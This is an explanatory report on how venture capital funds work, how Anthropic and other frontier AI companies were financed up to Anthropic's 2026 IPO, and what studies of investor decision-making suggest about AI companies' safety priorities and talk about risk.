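# How venture capital's ways of judging startups affect safety priorities and risk communication at AI companies

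## How venture capital works and how AI companies came to depend on it

Venture capital is money that investors pool in funds and put into young private companies in exchange for shares, hoping that a few will bring very large gains. Google and Amazon took it when they were small. So did most frontier AI companies outside the technology giants. Frontier AI companies are those that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

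Evaluation norms are venture investors' settled habits about what counts as a good reason to fund a company. Economists have measured them in startups of all kinds. People disagree about whether these norms also affect how AI companies talk about danger and which safety work those companies fund, and there is little direct evidence either way. As background, this section explains what venture funds reward and how much of the money in AI companies came from them.

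### How a fund makes its money

Pension funds, university endowments, rich families and sovereign wealth funds (which invest a state's savings) supply nearly all the money in a typical venture capital fund, as "limited partners". The "general partners", who run the venture firm, choose which companies to invest in and often sit on their boards. They usually take a yearly fee of around 2% of the fund and about a fifth of any profit.

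A fund typically lasts ten years, with a little room for extension. The general partners buy stakes in the first few years and must turn them into cash before the fund ends. Meanwhile, they try to raise the next fund, largely on the record of the last one.

Venture capital investors usually give a company money in rounds, a practice called staged financing. The first is often a seed round, and later ones carry letters, starting with Series A and Series B. Each later round depends on what the company achieved with the money from the one before, and each sets a new price for the whole company. A company that disappoints may find no investors for its next round, and then it usually closes or sells itself cheaply. Young companies rarely pay dividends, so investors get cash only at the "exit", when another company buys the startup or when the startup lists its shares on a stock exchange in an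 initial public offering (IPO).

A hypothetical fund shows how this arrangement affects an investor's priorities. The fund has $100 million and buys 20 stakes of $5 million each. Twelve of the companies fail and return nothing. Seven return exactly what the fund paid, $35 million in all. One returns 50 times its cost, or $250 million. The fund ends with $285 million, about 88% of it from one company. Investors call this pattern, in which one or two investments produce most of a fund's gains, power-law returns.

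If the partners had spotted one of the twelve failures in advance and bought a company that returned its cost instead, the fund would have ended with $290 million, which is barely different. If they had turned down the winner and bought another company that returned its cost, the fund would have ended with $40 million and lost most of its investors' money. Missing the winner costs about 50 times as much as backing a failure, which loses $5 million at worst. A general partner therefore has good reason to fear missing a winner far more than backing a failure, and to ask how large a company could become before asking how likely it is to survive. A dependable business that will double its money returns $10 million to the fund, just enough to cover two of the twelve failures.

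### Two things called risk

When venture investors speak of risk, they usually mean investment risk, the chance of losing money or gaining less than they hoped. People who worry about AI mostly mean safety risk, the chance that an AI system harms people, including those with no stake in the company. Either risk can be high while the other is low. A company whose chatbot nobody wants may lose all its investors' money without hurting anyone, and a company may earn its investors a fortune from a model that criminals use to break into hospitals' computer systems.

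The fund in the example can lose at most $5 million on any one company, and it loses that amount whether the company closes quietly for lack of customers or causes a disaster and goes bankrupt from the lawsuits. (The partners are as exposed to the disaster as everyone else, but that exposure does not appear in the fund's accounts.) Spreading the money over twenty companies also reduces investment risk, because one success pays for many failures. Harm does not average out this way, because if one AI company in twenty caused a catastrophe, the good conduct of the other nineteen would not undo it.

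A tolerance for risk that makes sense in a venture fund can't simply carry over to decisions about a dangerous technology, because investors can lose no more than their stake, while the harm to outsiders can be greater. Lawsuits, new regulation and departing customers can turn some of that harm into a loss for shareholders, and investors who foresee such losses have a financial reason to care about safety.

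### Which AI companies took venture money

Training a frontier model costs a great deal before anyone pays to use it, and banks seldom lend to companies without revenue, so selling shares was the obvious way to raise money. OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations, set up a for-profit arm in 2019 to take money from investors. Anthropic, Elon Musk's xAI and the French company Mistral all sold shares to venture funds within a few years of their founding. So did Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024.

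Some investors have stakes in more than one of these companies. ICONIQ Capital has backed both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*. Investing in two rivals makes sense for an investor who fears missing the winner more than backing a loser.

Parent companies, rather than venture investors, fund Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratories. DeepMind had venture backers until Google bought it in 2014. Its money now comes from Google's parent, Alphabet, which can draw on profits and the public markets. The Miami Herald (2026) reported that Alphabet had raised more than $85 billion in debt within a year and planned to sell tens of billions of dollars of new stock. Researchers at these laboratories may well feel commercial pressure, but nobody there has to persuade a venture capital firm to fund the next eighteen months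 of work. xAI has also moved from venture funding to a parent company. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* notes that SpaceX now owns it, and SpaceX went public in June 2026.

### Anthropic's path from first round to stock exchange

Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in early 2021, shows how quickly a company's source of money can change. Its first backers were mostly not venture funds. Anthropic (2021) announced a $124 million Series A that May, led by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The other backers it named were the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, James McClave and a nonprofit called the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Tallinn and Moskovitz were already major donors to research on the dangers of advanced AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said the company expected to "concentrate on research in the immediate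 term", which would be an unusual plan to present to venture investors, whose funds typically run for ten years.

Anthropic raised $580 million in its Series B in 2022. It named Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, as the lead investor, and his colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh also took part. Anthropic had around 40 people at the time and wanted the money chiefly for large-scale computing experiments. FTX collapsed that November.

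Google, a cloud provider, invested next, before any venture firm took a leading role. It put in $300 million at the end of 2022 for an estimated 10% of the company, though the press learned of the investment only later, according to Fortune (2023).

The venture firm Spark Capital led Anthropic's $450 million Series C in May 2023. Their relationship looks like the usual one between a venture firm and a startup. Yasmin Razavi, a general partner at Spark, joined the board, and Anthropic talked about expanding its products and meeting demand as well as about safety research. The change in tone since 2021 may reflect the fact that Anthropic by then had a product, Claude, which it would have had reason to discuss with any audience.

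Four months later, Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, well over twice the total from all earlier rounds. The deal made Amazon's cloud division Anthropic's primary cloud provider and gave Anthropic access to Amazon's AI chips, according to Anthropic's *Expanding access to safer AI with Amazon*.

Venture firms kept investing after this. Lightspeed Venture Partners led Anthropic's $3.5 billion Series E in March 2025, and that September it co-led the $13 billion Series F with ICONIQ and the fund manager Fidelity. But Anthropic's published list of Series F investors also included the Qatar Investment Authority, Singapore's sovereign fund GIC and the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan. Institutions like these normally invest in venture funds as limited partners, but here they bought the shares directly.

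GIC became a lead investor in Anthropic in February 2026, when it led the $30 billion Series G with the investment firm Coatue. Sequoia Capital and Lightspeed took part but did not lead, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the round included some of the $15 billion that Nvidia and Microsoft had promised the previous November, in a deal that also committed Anthropic to buy about $30 billion of computing from Microsoft.

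In its last private round, in May 2026, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a "post-money" valuation of $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Post-money means that the valuation includes the new cash, so the investors together got a little under 7% of the company. Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia led the round. The big cloud companies had already committed $15 billion of the $65 billion.

By then Anthropic was raising money to pay future bills. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the registration document that a US company files before it first sells shares to the public. He found that Anthropic had raised $141 billion in its lifetime and still had $131 billion of it, against commitments to buy roughly $800 billion of computing. The first three lettered rounds, including Spark's, make up less than 1% of the $141 billion.

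On November 18, 2026, Anthropic priced its IPO at $83 a share. It sold 980 million shares for a record $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Anthropic also sold $26 billion of shares privately at the same price to Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and several chipmakers. The resulting valuation was $1.5 trillion (Lichtenberg, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, 2026). The shares closed their first day at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

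This was the exit for the early investors, though they have cashed out little of their investment so far. Only about 24 million of the 980 million shares sold came from existing shareholders. The rest were new shares that Anthropic issued to raise money for itself.

### How much of this is venture money?

The announcements mostly give investors' names without amounts, so outsiders cannot work out an exact share. The valuation at each round is a better guide to which investors' logic applied at the time. The table compares these valuations with the $1.5 trillion of November 2026. The May 2023 figure comes from Fortune and the later ones from KSL. The multiples overstate what investors gained per share, because each later share issue diluted earlier holders.

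| Round | Date | Valuation | $1.5 trillion as a multiple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Series C | May 2023 | nearly $5 billion | about 300 |
| Series E | March 2025 | $61.5 billion | about 24 |
| Series F | September 2025 | $183 billion | about 8 |
| Series G | February 2026 | $380 billion | about 4 |
| Series H | May 2026 | $965 billion | about 1.6 |

Spark's stake is the kind of winner that can make a whole fund profitable. Investors in the May 2026 round could not reasonably have hoped for a similar return, because a 50-fold gain would require Anthropic to be worth about $48 trillion, more than the United States produces in a year. Although Sequoia is a venture firm and helped lead that round, it can't have been making the kind of bet described in the 20-stake example. It was buying part of a business with $47 billion in annualized revenue, much as a manager of public shares would.

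A venture fund profits only if its shares rise, but the cloud companies Amazon and Google also gain by selling Anthropic computing capacity. According to Lichtenberg's account of the final prospectus, the two have invested roughly $51 billion in Anthropic, which has committed to spend at least $231 billion with them by 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. They also resell its models for a fee. Sales through cloud marketplaces, including Microsoft's, made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Amazon and Google also sell competing models. Together they own 28% of Anthropic, but none of their shares carries a vote, and the co-founders kept control through a special share. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of its non-voting stock as "primarily strategic business partners", which seems fair, since Amazon and Google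 would still have an interest in Anthropic's growth if its share price fell.

Public shareholders are even further from the venture model. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of its IPO shares for retail investors, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). These investors don't meet the founders and can't withhold money from a next funding round, but they can sell their shares on any trading day. OpenAI plans to list in 2027 and would then answer to the same kind of shareholder. Research on how venture investors pick startups therefore fits Spark's 2023 decision quite well, and probably fits the early backers of Mistral and Safe Superintelligence too. It applies much less well to GIC in 2026, and even less well to a retail investor who bought shares at $83.

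## What investors look for in a startup: surveys and field experiments

Between November 2015 and March 2016, Gompers, Gornall and colleagues emailed nearly 18,000 venture capitalists a questionnaire about how they find, choose, price and manage their investments. *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?* (2016) reports the answers of 885 of them, at 681 firms. These answers show what venture capitalists believe they do. Other researchers have observed what investors respond to in practice and how their choices turn out, and those findings differ somewhat from the survey answers.

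### What venture capitalists say

Gompers and colleagues took names from the alumni lists of the Chicago, Harvard and Stanford business schools, a fellowship programme, the US trade association and a commercial database. Between 19% and 37% of the alumni and fellows replied. The database was by far the longest list, and only 4% of the people in it replied, so the overall response rate was about 6%. The researchers acknowledge that their sample probably leans towards successful investors. But nine of the ten most active venture firms took part, and the respondents' firms managed 63% of US venture money.

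The median firm considered 200 companies a year. It met the managers of 50, discussed 20 among its partners, investigated 12 closely and invested in four. A tenth of investments began with a founder who approached the firm without an introduction. Most of the rest came through professional contacts, other investors or the firm's own search.

Gompers and colleagues asked which factors mattered when choosing a company and which mattered most. The table gives the percentage of firms that named each factor, then the percentage that ranked it first, both overall and among firms that invest only in information technology or only in healthcare.

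| Factor | Named as important | Ranked first | Ranked first, IT | Ranked first, healthcare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team | 95% | 47% | 50% | 32% |
| Business model | 83% | 10% | 10% | 6% |
| Product | 74% | 13% | 12% | 34% |
| Market | 68% | 8% | 13% | 6% |
| Valuation | 56% | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| Fit with the fund | 50% | 14% | 9% | 9% |
| Investor's ability to add value | 46% | 2% | 1% | 1% |
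| Industry | 31% | 6% | 3% | 9% |

Nearly all firms say nearly every factor matters, so how they rank the factors is more informative than which ones they mention. About half ranked the team first, and 37% ranked one of business model, product, market or industry first.

Healthcare investors were the exception, ranking the product first slightly more often than the team, perhaps because a founder's energy can't get an ineffective drug through clinical trials. When asked what they wanted in a team, 77% of them named industry experience, compared with 55% of IT investors, who valued passion more.

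The survey's eight factors don't include harm to people outside the company. Investors who worried about it would have had to count it under product or industry, so the answers don't show how much weight they gave it. The survey also closed three years before OpenAI set up its for-profit arm, so it can't show what investors in AI companies ask about now.

### Prices without forecasts

Business schools teach that a company is worth the cash it will produce in future, marked down for delay and risk. 22% of the venture firms used this method, called net present value, while 63% used a cruder measure, the number of times over they would get their money back. Firms that used the cruder measure wanted an average of 5.5 times their investment, and those that invested only in early rounds wanted 7.5 times.

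A fifth of the firms did not forecast a company's cash flows. That is understandable, since respondents reported that only 28% of their companies met their projections. About half set the price without needing a forecast. They decided how much to invest and what share of the company they wanted, which determined the valuation. For example, an investor who puts in $2 million for a 20% share values the company at $10 million.

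The firms also departed from finance theory in how they handled investment risk. The theory recommends demanding a higher return only for market risk, because a fund with many companies can spread the risk that any one product fails but not the risk that the whole market falls. Only 5% of the firms gave more weight to market risk. Another 36% made no adjustment for risk, 42% treated all risk alike, and 14% demanded more for risks specific to one company. Safety risk would enter any of these calculations only if the harm was likely to cost the company money.

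There are reasons to doubt the respondents' account of themselves. About 44% said they often made investment decisions on gut feeling, while only 11% analysed their past decisions with numbers. The median respondent reported returns in the top quarter of the industry, which seems high even for a sample that leans towards successful investors. Almost all attributed both the successes and the failures of companies to the team. Venture capitalists did not cite their own contributions as a reason for either, which Gornall called surprising in a later summary of the survey.

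### What investors click on

Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws (2014), in *Attracting Early Stage Investors*, tested investors' behaviour directly on AngelList, a website where startups seek money from angel investors, who put their own money into companies at the earliest stage. AngelList regularly emailed its members about promising startups. Each email described the idea and how much the founders hoped to raise. It could also include the founders' backgrounds, the names of existing investors, and the startup's traction, meaning measurable signs that people are taking up the product, such as users, revenue or growth.

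AngelList included each of these categories only if it was impressive enough. The founders' background qualified, for example, if they had studied somewhere like Stanford or worked somewhere like Google. Readers could therefore take a missing category as a sign that there was little to report.

For eight weeks in the summer of 2013, the researchers randomly hid some of the qualifying information about each startup, so that different investors saw different details. They sent 16,981 emails about 21 startups to 4,494 investors, who opened nearly half of them. Investors clicked through to the startup's profile from 16.5% of the emails they opened. Information about the team raised that rate by 2.2 percentage points, or about 13%. Information about traction raised it by 1.6 points and information about existing investors by 1.0, but neither effect was statistically distinguishable from zero.

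When Bernstein and colleagues looked only at the emails that AngelList would have sent anyway, with no information randomly hidden, the apparent effect of traction more than doubled, to 3.7 points, and that of the team rose to 4.6. Startups with good founders also tend to have good ideas and eager users, so anyone who only observes which companies attract interest will attribute to each quality some of the effect of the others. Anyone who tries to infer what investors were rewarding from which AI companies raised money faces the same problem.

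Investors with no previous investments, about 18% of the sample, responded to all three kinds of information, while experienced investors responded only to information about the team. Experienced investors may have learned that having a few early users predicts little, or beginners may not trust their own judgment of people and so rely on whatever other information they can find.

The estimates for team and traction are only 0.6 points apart, and the fact that only one is statistically significant does not establish that investors care more about the team. Every email included the idea, so the experiment did not test whether the team matters more than the idea. Bernstein told Zimmerman (2015), in *Shai Bernstein*, that the experiment concerned investors' initial filtering, and that an early investor might cut 1,000 business plans a year down to 50 meetings and then two investments. Still,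 investors who clicked were about 15 points more likely to ask for an introduction and perhaps 3 to 6 points more likely to invest. The published version, *Attracting Early-Stage Investors* (Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws, 2017), disclosed that Laws was AngelList's chief operating officer.

Investors seem to care about the team partly because they value the founders' ability to carry the idea out. The team could also matter as a clue to the idea's quality, since a talented founder with other options who chooses an idea is vouching for it. If that were the only reason, investors who knew the startup's industry should have needed the clue less, but they responded to the team just as strongly as other investors did.

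The investors, however, mostly saw the names of universities and employers. By that standard, Anthropic's founders, who came from OpenAI, had credentials about as strong as anyone's, and so did Ilya Sutskever at Safe Superintelligence. Investors readily funded both companies, which is consistent with the credentials mattering but doesn't prove that they were the reason.

### The jockey and the horse

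Venture capitalists have long argued about whether to bet on the jockey (the managers) or the horse (the business). *Should Investors Bet on the Jockey or the Horse?* (Kaplan, Sensoy and Strömberg, 2009) examines which of the two lasts. It follows 50 venture-financed companies from an early business plan to a stock market listing, typically about three years later, and then to an annual report about three years after that. At the time of the plan, the median company was 23 months old and had no revenue.

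Only one of the 50 companies changed its main line of business, but many changed their top executives. At listing, 72% of the chief executives had held the job when the company wrote its business plan, and by the later annual report only 44% had. About half of the next four top executives were new by the listing. Roughly half of the companies stressed their staff's expertise in the business plan, but only 16% did so at listing.

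Kaplan and colleagues concluded that, at the margin, investors in startups should put more weight on the business than on the managers, because a company can replace weak managers more easily than a weak idea. They found a similar pattern among companies that listed in 2004, 7.5% of which had changed their line of business.

Every company in both samples went public. The samples leave out companies that stuck to a bad idea and failed, as well as those that recovered by switching to a better idea and were then bought by a larger firm. Without these companies, the study can't show whether sticking to the original business makes success more likely. Also, 31 of the 50 listings took place between 1998 and 2000, at the height of the technology boom. The study does show that a company can lose its founders and still succeed, which contradicts the view of some investors that a company is inseparable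 from its founders.

This and the AngelList result can both be true, because a startup may need its founder at first but be able to replace them once it has patents, customers and a product. But investors can benefit from that only if they have the power to replace the founder. Amazon and Google own more than a quarter of Anthropic, for example, but their shares carry no votes. If later investors can't easily replace bad leaders, the first investors' judgment of those leaders matters more.

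### Is gut feeling any good?

Laura Huang, who studies investors, once asked one how he chose his investments. He rubbed his belly and said "I do that", according to Blanding (2018).

In *Managing the Unknowable*, Huang and Pearce (2015) studied how investors use gut feel. The experienced angel investors they interviewed did read business plans. But when a plan conflicted with their impression of the founder, they trusted their impression, because founders routinely project steep revenue growth. They expected to lose their whole stake in most companies and were looking for one or two enormous successes. They even sought out risks that nobody could estimate, because they thought those risks offered the biggest gains.

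Huang and Pearce then gave 135 other angels one of four versions of a business plan, which paired a strong or weak business with quotations from the founder that made a good or bad impression. In one quotation meant to impress, the founder described being three months behind on the house payments, having no money to pay three employees, and deciding to get back to work. The angels rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to invest.

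| | Good impression of founder | Bad impression of founder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong business | 3.59 | 2.60 |
| Weak business | 2.82 | 2.42 |

As the interviews had suggested, angels rated a good founder with a weak business slightly higher than a bad founder with a strong one. Both scores were below the midpoint of the scale, however, so the typical angel was inclined to turn down both. An appealing founder made a weak business a little less unattractive, but investors were keen only when they liked both the founder and the business.

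The founder with the unpaid employees was supposed to make a good impression by persisting despite discouraging evidence. Investors have good reason to want such persistence, since they can lose only their stake and have invested in other companies. The experiment did not address whether it is equally desirable in someone who must decide whether to halt work on a dangerous system.

In a third study, 90 experienced angel investors watched recordings of 90 pitches from technology competitions, with three investors rating each pitch. Four years later, Huang and Pearce checked what had happened to the companies. They counted a company as a "homerun" if it had gone public, been sold successfully or returned more than ten times the investment. Ratings of the founder predicted which companies became homeruns, but not which survived or grew. Ratings of the business predicted none of these outcomes.

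If this holds up, gut feeling helps investors find homeruns, which a fund with power-law returns needs most. But the study had only six. Huang and Pearce got the same result with a statistical method for rare events, which helps, but six companies are too few for much certainty under any method. Angels also answer only to themselves, while venture capitalists must persuade their partners and, ultimately, the people whose money they manage. Huang and Pearce suspected that investors who must justify their choices to others would rely more on formal analysis. Still, 44% of venture respondents often went with their gut, which suggests that this pressure doesn't always have that effect.

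### Investors against an algorithm

A larger test came from France, where the statistical office regularly surveys new founders. In *Machine Learning About Venture Capital Choices*, Lyonnet and Stern (2025) linked those surveys to tax records for 121,936 companies founded between 1998 and 2010. They could therefore see what happened to companies that investors did not fund, which venture capital researchers usually cannot.

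Researchers trained an algorithm on companies from 1998, 2002 and 2006 to predict each company's revenue five years after its founding, using only facts an investor could learn at a first look. They then tested it on companies from 2010, which were not in the training data. Investors and the algorithm agreed to a considerable extent. In a version that predicted whether a company would be sold or go public, the median venture-backed company ranked above 83% of all new companies.

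Yet investors also funded companies that the algorithm correctly predicted would do badly, and passed over others that it correctly predicted would do well. Lyonnet and Stern estimated that dropping the worst-ranked half of their companies would have raised investors' average return multiple by 40%, while investing only in the algorithm's top 1% would have raised it by nearly 200%. As in the 20-stake fund, missing good companies reduced returns much more than backing bad ones did.

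Lyonnet and Stern inferred these returns from revenue, because a company without investors has no investment return to measure. Some of the overlooked companies may never have wanted venture money. When the researchers considered only the best-ranked companies in the same industries and places as the venture-backed ones, the estimated gain fell to 50%, which is still large.

Graduates of elite schools, founders in Paris and men succeeded more often than others, so investors were right to consider these traits, but they gave them too much weight. Relative to the normal rate of funding, elite graduates were three times as likely to receive venture money as their prospects justified, Paris founders twice as likely, and men 1.4 times as likely. Lyonnet and Stern think that investors picture the typical big winner and favour founders who resemble it, even though most founders with these traits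 don't win.

The French result makes the AngelList one less reassuring, because investors can be right that the team matters and still pay too much attention to its credentials. Lyonnet and Stern cite a similar finding from an American study. Jang and Kaplan (2023) had access to the records of an early-stage venture firm and found that it was skilled at identifying strong startups but put too much weight on the founding team.

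Lyonnet and Stern also cite Bonelli (2023), who found that venture firms that rely on data are better at avoiding failures but less likely to find the huge successes. This could leave a fund that depends on one winner worse off.

These findings are weak evidence of how well investors chose among frontier AI companies. The average company in the French test group had revenue of €160,000 in its fifth year, and the threshold for the top 1% was only about €2.1 million. An algorithm that learned from bakeries and small software firms would have had no basis for judging a plan to spend hundreds of millions on computing. Investors could well favour AI founders who look like earlier winners too, but the size of the mistake estimated from the French companies can't be applied to AI.

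### Paying for information in steps

Investors who know they can't reliably pick winners can also protect themselves through staged financing, in which they invest a smaller amount first to learn about a company before committing most of their money.

Suppose a startup needs $10 million and has a one in ten chance of being worth $80 million to its investors. Otherwise it will be worth nothing. Investors who commit all the money at once get back $8 million on average, a loss of $2 million. Now suppose the first $1 million pays for a test that reveals whether the idea works. Nine times out of ten it doesn't, and the investors stop investing, having lost $1 million. One time in ten it does, and they put in the other $9 million and make $70 million overall. On average they gain $6.1 million. The startup's odds, total cost and final value haven't changed, so the improvement comes entirely from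 the investors' ability to stop after a failed test.

If the test costs $8 million instead of $1 million, the investors lose $200,000 on average and should refuse. Investors may therefore fund only the cheaper to test of two ideas with the same chance of success and the same reward.

Venture capitalists' contracts fit this logic. In the survey by Gompers and colleagues, 81% of investments came with the right to take part in the company's next round. This right lets investors act on what they learned from the first round, and it was the term they were least willing to negotiate.

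The falling cost of testing startup ideas has changed how venture capitalists invest. From 2006, Amazon's cloud service let young software companies rent computing power in small amounts instead of buying their own machines, according to a 2017 summary of *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*. In the paper itself, Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018) found that investors responded with "spray and pray" investing, giving a little money to more startups, overseeing them lightly, and abandoning them more readily. In a 2013 draft, Ewens and colleagues had found this pattern strongest in the industries where the cost of starting a company had fallen most. The teams that investors funded were often young and unproven.

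Two effects of this change are relevant to AI. First, startups get less oversight early on. A partner who holds many small stakes has little reason to spend much time supervising any of them, and a startup may settle how it makes decisions before an outsider looks closely. Second, the change affects what gets built. Ewens and colleagues found that innovation grew disproportionately where investors could learn about an idea's prospects quickly and cheaply, while complex technologies, whose first tests cost more and reveal less, declined in relative terms.

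Small companies that build products on someone else's AI model fit this account well, because they can rent the model and find out within weeks whether customers like the product. Frontier AI companies mostly don't fit it. Anthropic's first two rounds came to about $700 million, so they weren't small bets of the kind investors spread across many startups, and Spark's seat on its board gives it more than a minimal role in governance.

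Funding stages still matter at a frontier AI company because each round gives its managers a reason to produce whatever evidence the next investors will want. AI companies' safety frameworks also proceed in stages, with tests of one model before work on a stronger one. But staged investment depends on a failed test losing no more than the money spent on it, and a dangerous model could cause greater losses.

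### People first, numbers later

The survey by Gompers and colleagues suggests that investors who want evidence at every stage are less hard-headed at the start than one might expect. The table compares firms that invest only in seed and early rounds with firms that invest only in middle and late rounds.

| | Early-stage firms | Late-stage firms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ranked the team first | 53% | 39% |
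| Ranked business model, product, market or industry first | 32% | 42% |
| Named valuation as important | 47% | 74% |
| Used no financial measure | 17% | 1% |
| Did not forecast cash flows | 31% | 7% |
| Often decided on gut feeling | 48% | 37% |
| Average hours investigating a company | 81 | 184 |

A company with no product has no customers to call and no accounts to check, so early investors judge the founders and their account of what the company could become. Later investors have financial figures, and nearly all use them. Anthropic's first investors had a group of researchers and a plan to judge, while its investors in May 2026 could examine a large business. Still, more than a third of the late-stage firms ranked the team first, and about as many often relied on gut feeling.

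These figures cast some doubt on the idea that venture capital teaches founders to respect only a track record. The investors who matter most to a new company are used to acting on predictions, and a warning about how an untested AI system could fail is also a prediction. But an investor who bets on a startup's success can make a fortune if the prediction is right and loses only the stake if it is wrong. Acting on a warning offers no such gain, so investors who readily bet on unproven success may still be reluctant to pay for protection against unproven danger.

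## What founders learn to signal

A founder pitching to an investor knows things the investor can't see, such as whether the software keeps crashing or whether the first customers are friends doing a favour. The investor can ask, but a founder with bad news may not want to share it. Investors therefore rely on signals, which are acts or statements they can observe and use to infer qualities they can't see directly. Founders pitch many times and learn which signals bring in money.

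### When a signal is informative

The economist Michael Spence explained signalling in 1973, using the example of job applicants who take degrees to show employers that they are capable. Signalling works the same way for startups. Suppose two founders sell software to hospitals. One product works and the other doesn't, and an investor can't tell which is which. Winning the investment is worth $2 million to either founder.

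Each founder could run the software in a real hospital for three months. This would cost the founder with the working product $100,000 in staff time. The founder whose product doesn't work would have to spend $3 million on people to do the software's job secretly by hand. If completing the trial is worth $2 million to either founder, the first gains $1.9 million by running it, while the second would lose $1 million and doesn't try. An investor who sees a completed trial can therefore conclude that the software works.

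In general, a signal separates good startups from bad ones if sending it costs the good ones less than they gain and the bad ones more than they gain. An expensive office costs both founders the same, so it doesn't help the investor judge their software. If faking the trial cost only $1 million, both founders would run one, and the investor would learn nothing from it.

A founder can say "our software works" without immediate consequences, whether or not it is true. The statement is informative only if lying hurts the founder later, because the investor checks, sues or warns other investors. The same is true when an AI company says it takes safety seriously, since a careless company can say so too.

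Most real signals fall between the hospital trial and the bare statement. A past job at Google, which AngelList showed to investors, is hard to fake. Many investors also look for passion, which is much easier to fake.

### Questions about gains and questions about losses

The closest quantitative evidence on how investors respond to talk of risk in a pitch comes from a startup competition. In *We Ask Men to Win and Women Not to Lose*, Kanze, Huang and colleagues (2018) transcribed the question sessions at TechCrunch Disrupt in New York from 2010 to 2016. Founders from 189 companies each pitched for six minutes and then answered investors' questions for another six.

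Psychologists distinguish a "promotion" focus, on making gains, from a "prevention" focus, on avoiding losses. Investors' questions about winning customers, market size, sales growth and the founder's vision counted as promotion, while questions about keeping customers, market share, profit margins and stability counted as prevention. Of the 1,857 questions, 1,057 were promotion, 637 were prevention, and the rest were neutral.

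Male and female investors alike mostly asked male founders about gains and female founders about losses. According to Academy of Management's *Investor Biases Widen the Startup Funding Gender Gap* (2018), 67% of the questions to men were about gains. In 160 of the 189 companies, the founders' answers had the same focus as the questions.

Companies that faced mostly questions about gains raised an average of $16.8 million over their lifetimes, compared with $2.3 million for those that faced mostly questions about losses. In the second group, founders who answered in terms of gains anyway raised $7.9 million on average, while those who answered in terms of losses raised about $563,000. This last comparison covers only 29 companies, so one or two large funding rounds could account for much of the difference.

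Investors may also have asked worried questions of startups with real problems, and those startups would have raised less money anyway. Kanze and colleagues adjusted for each company's age, capital needs, founders' experience and AngelList quality score, and the type of question still predicted funding. But the investors in the room could have noticed problems that the score missed.

To deal with this, the researchers had 194 angel investors listen to four recorded question sessions and divide an imaginary $400,000 among the startups. The recordings all used the same voices and left out any figures about the businesses. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 106 members of the public. The table shows the average amount given to each startup.

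| Session | Angel investors | Members of the public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions about gains (average across both kinds of answer) | $133,259 | $124,151 |
| Questions about losses, answers about gains | $81,113 | $96,321 |
| Questions about losses, answers about losses | $52,369 | $55,377 |

Angel investors gave 55% more to founders who answered a question about losses by talking about gains, but those founders still got much less than founders who were asked about gains. The questions supposedly came from a partner at the listener's own fund, so listeners may have taken a question about losses as a sign that the partner had spotted a problem.

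Business schools now teach founders to redirect investors' questions. Columbia Business School suggests that a founder asked about defending market share should talk instead about how large and fast-growing the market is. Kanze's team planned to train randomly chosen founders in this technique and see whether they raised more money.

Signalling theory suggests that founders won't keep benefiting from answering questions about losses by talking about gains, because any founder can learn to do it. Once most have, investors learn nothing about a startup from such an answer, but a founder who still answers directly about losses may seem unusually worried. A habit of avoiding questions about risk could spread this way without any founder lying.

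The study was about business risk and was meant to explain why women raise less money than men. The losses were things like departing customers and thin margins, so the results don't show how investors react when a founder says a product could hurt people. Only 23 of the 189 founders were women.

The researchers' definitions also make it hard to extend the results to safety risk. They counted a question about a customer's "pain point" as a question about gains, because the startup hoped to profit by solving the problem. They also didn't count questions about a security product as prevention, since the startup's own security wasn't in doubt. By that reasoning, a founder who called AI dangerous and offered a safer version might well be talking about gains. Kanze and colleagues suggested that investors might reward prevention talk in fields devoted to reducing harm, but they didn't test this.

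### Enthusiasm on camera

Investors also respond to how founders speak. In *Persuading Investors*, Hu and Ma (2025) analysed 1,139 videos from startups applying to five American accelerators, which give young companies a small standard investment and some training. The videos typically lasted just over a minute. Hu and Ma used software to rate the founders' facial expressions, tone of voice and choice of words, then combined these ratings into one score for how positive the pitch was.

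About 8.5% of the applicants got funding. The rate was 12.3% for the most positive fifth of pitches and 6.1% for the least positive fifth. The relationship held when Hu and Ma accounted for the founders' education and work experience. Founders who used friendlier words were more likely to get funding, but those who talked more about their own ability were less likely to, which somewhat surprised the researchers.

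Enthusiasm was not a good signal. Among the companies that got money, those with enthusiastic founders grew more slowly, were less likely to raise more venture capital and were less likely to survive.

Hu and Ma favour the explanation that investors set a lower bar for positive pitches. Suppose an accelerator accepts cheerful founders whose ideas deserve at least six out of ten, but gloomy ones only if their ideas deserve at least eight. The gloomy founders it funds will do better on average even if mood has no effect on business, so their better results don't show that enthusiasm harms a company.

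Hu and Ma also had 102 management students watch ten pitches each, choose investments and estimate each startup's chance of survival. When a pitch was one standard deviation more positive, the students' estimates rose by 2 percentage points, but among funded startups the actual survival rate was about 12 points lower. Hu and Ma attributed about 82% of the effect of delivery to mistaken beliefs of this kind, and the rest to the students liking positive founders.

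Enthusiasm might still help investors spot the rare, exceptionally successful startup, as impressions of founders did in Huang and Pearce's small sample. Hu and Ma couldn't test this properly because few of their startups had gone public or been acquired. On their rougher measures of exceptional success, positivity had either a negative relationship with success or no clear relationship.

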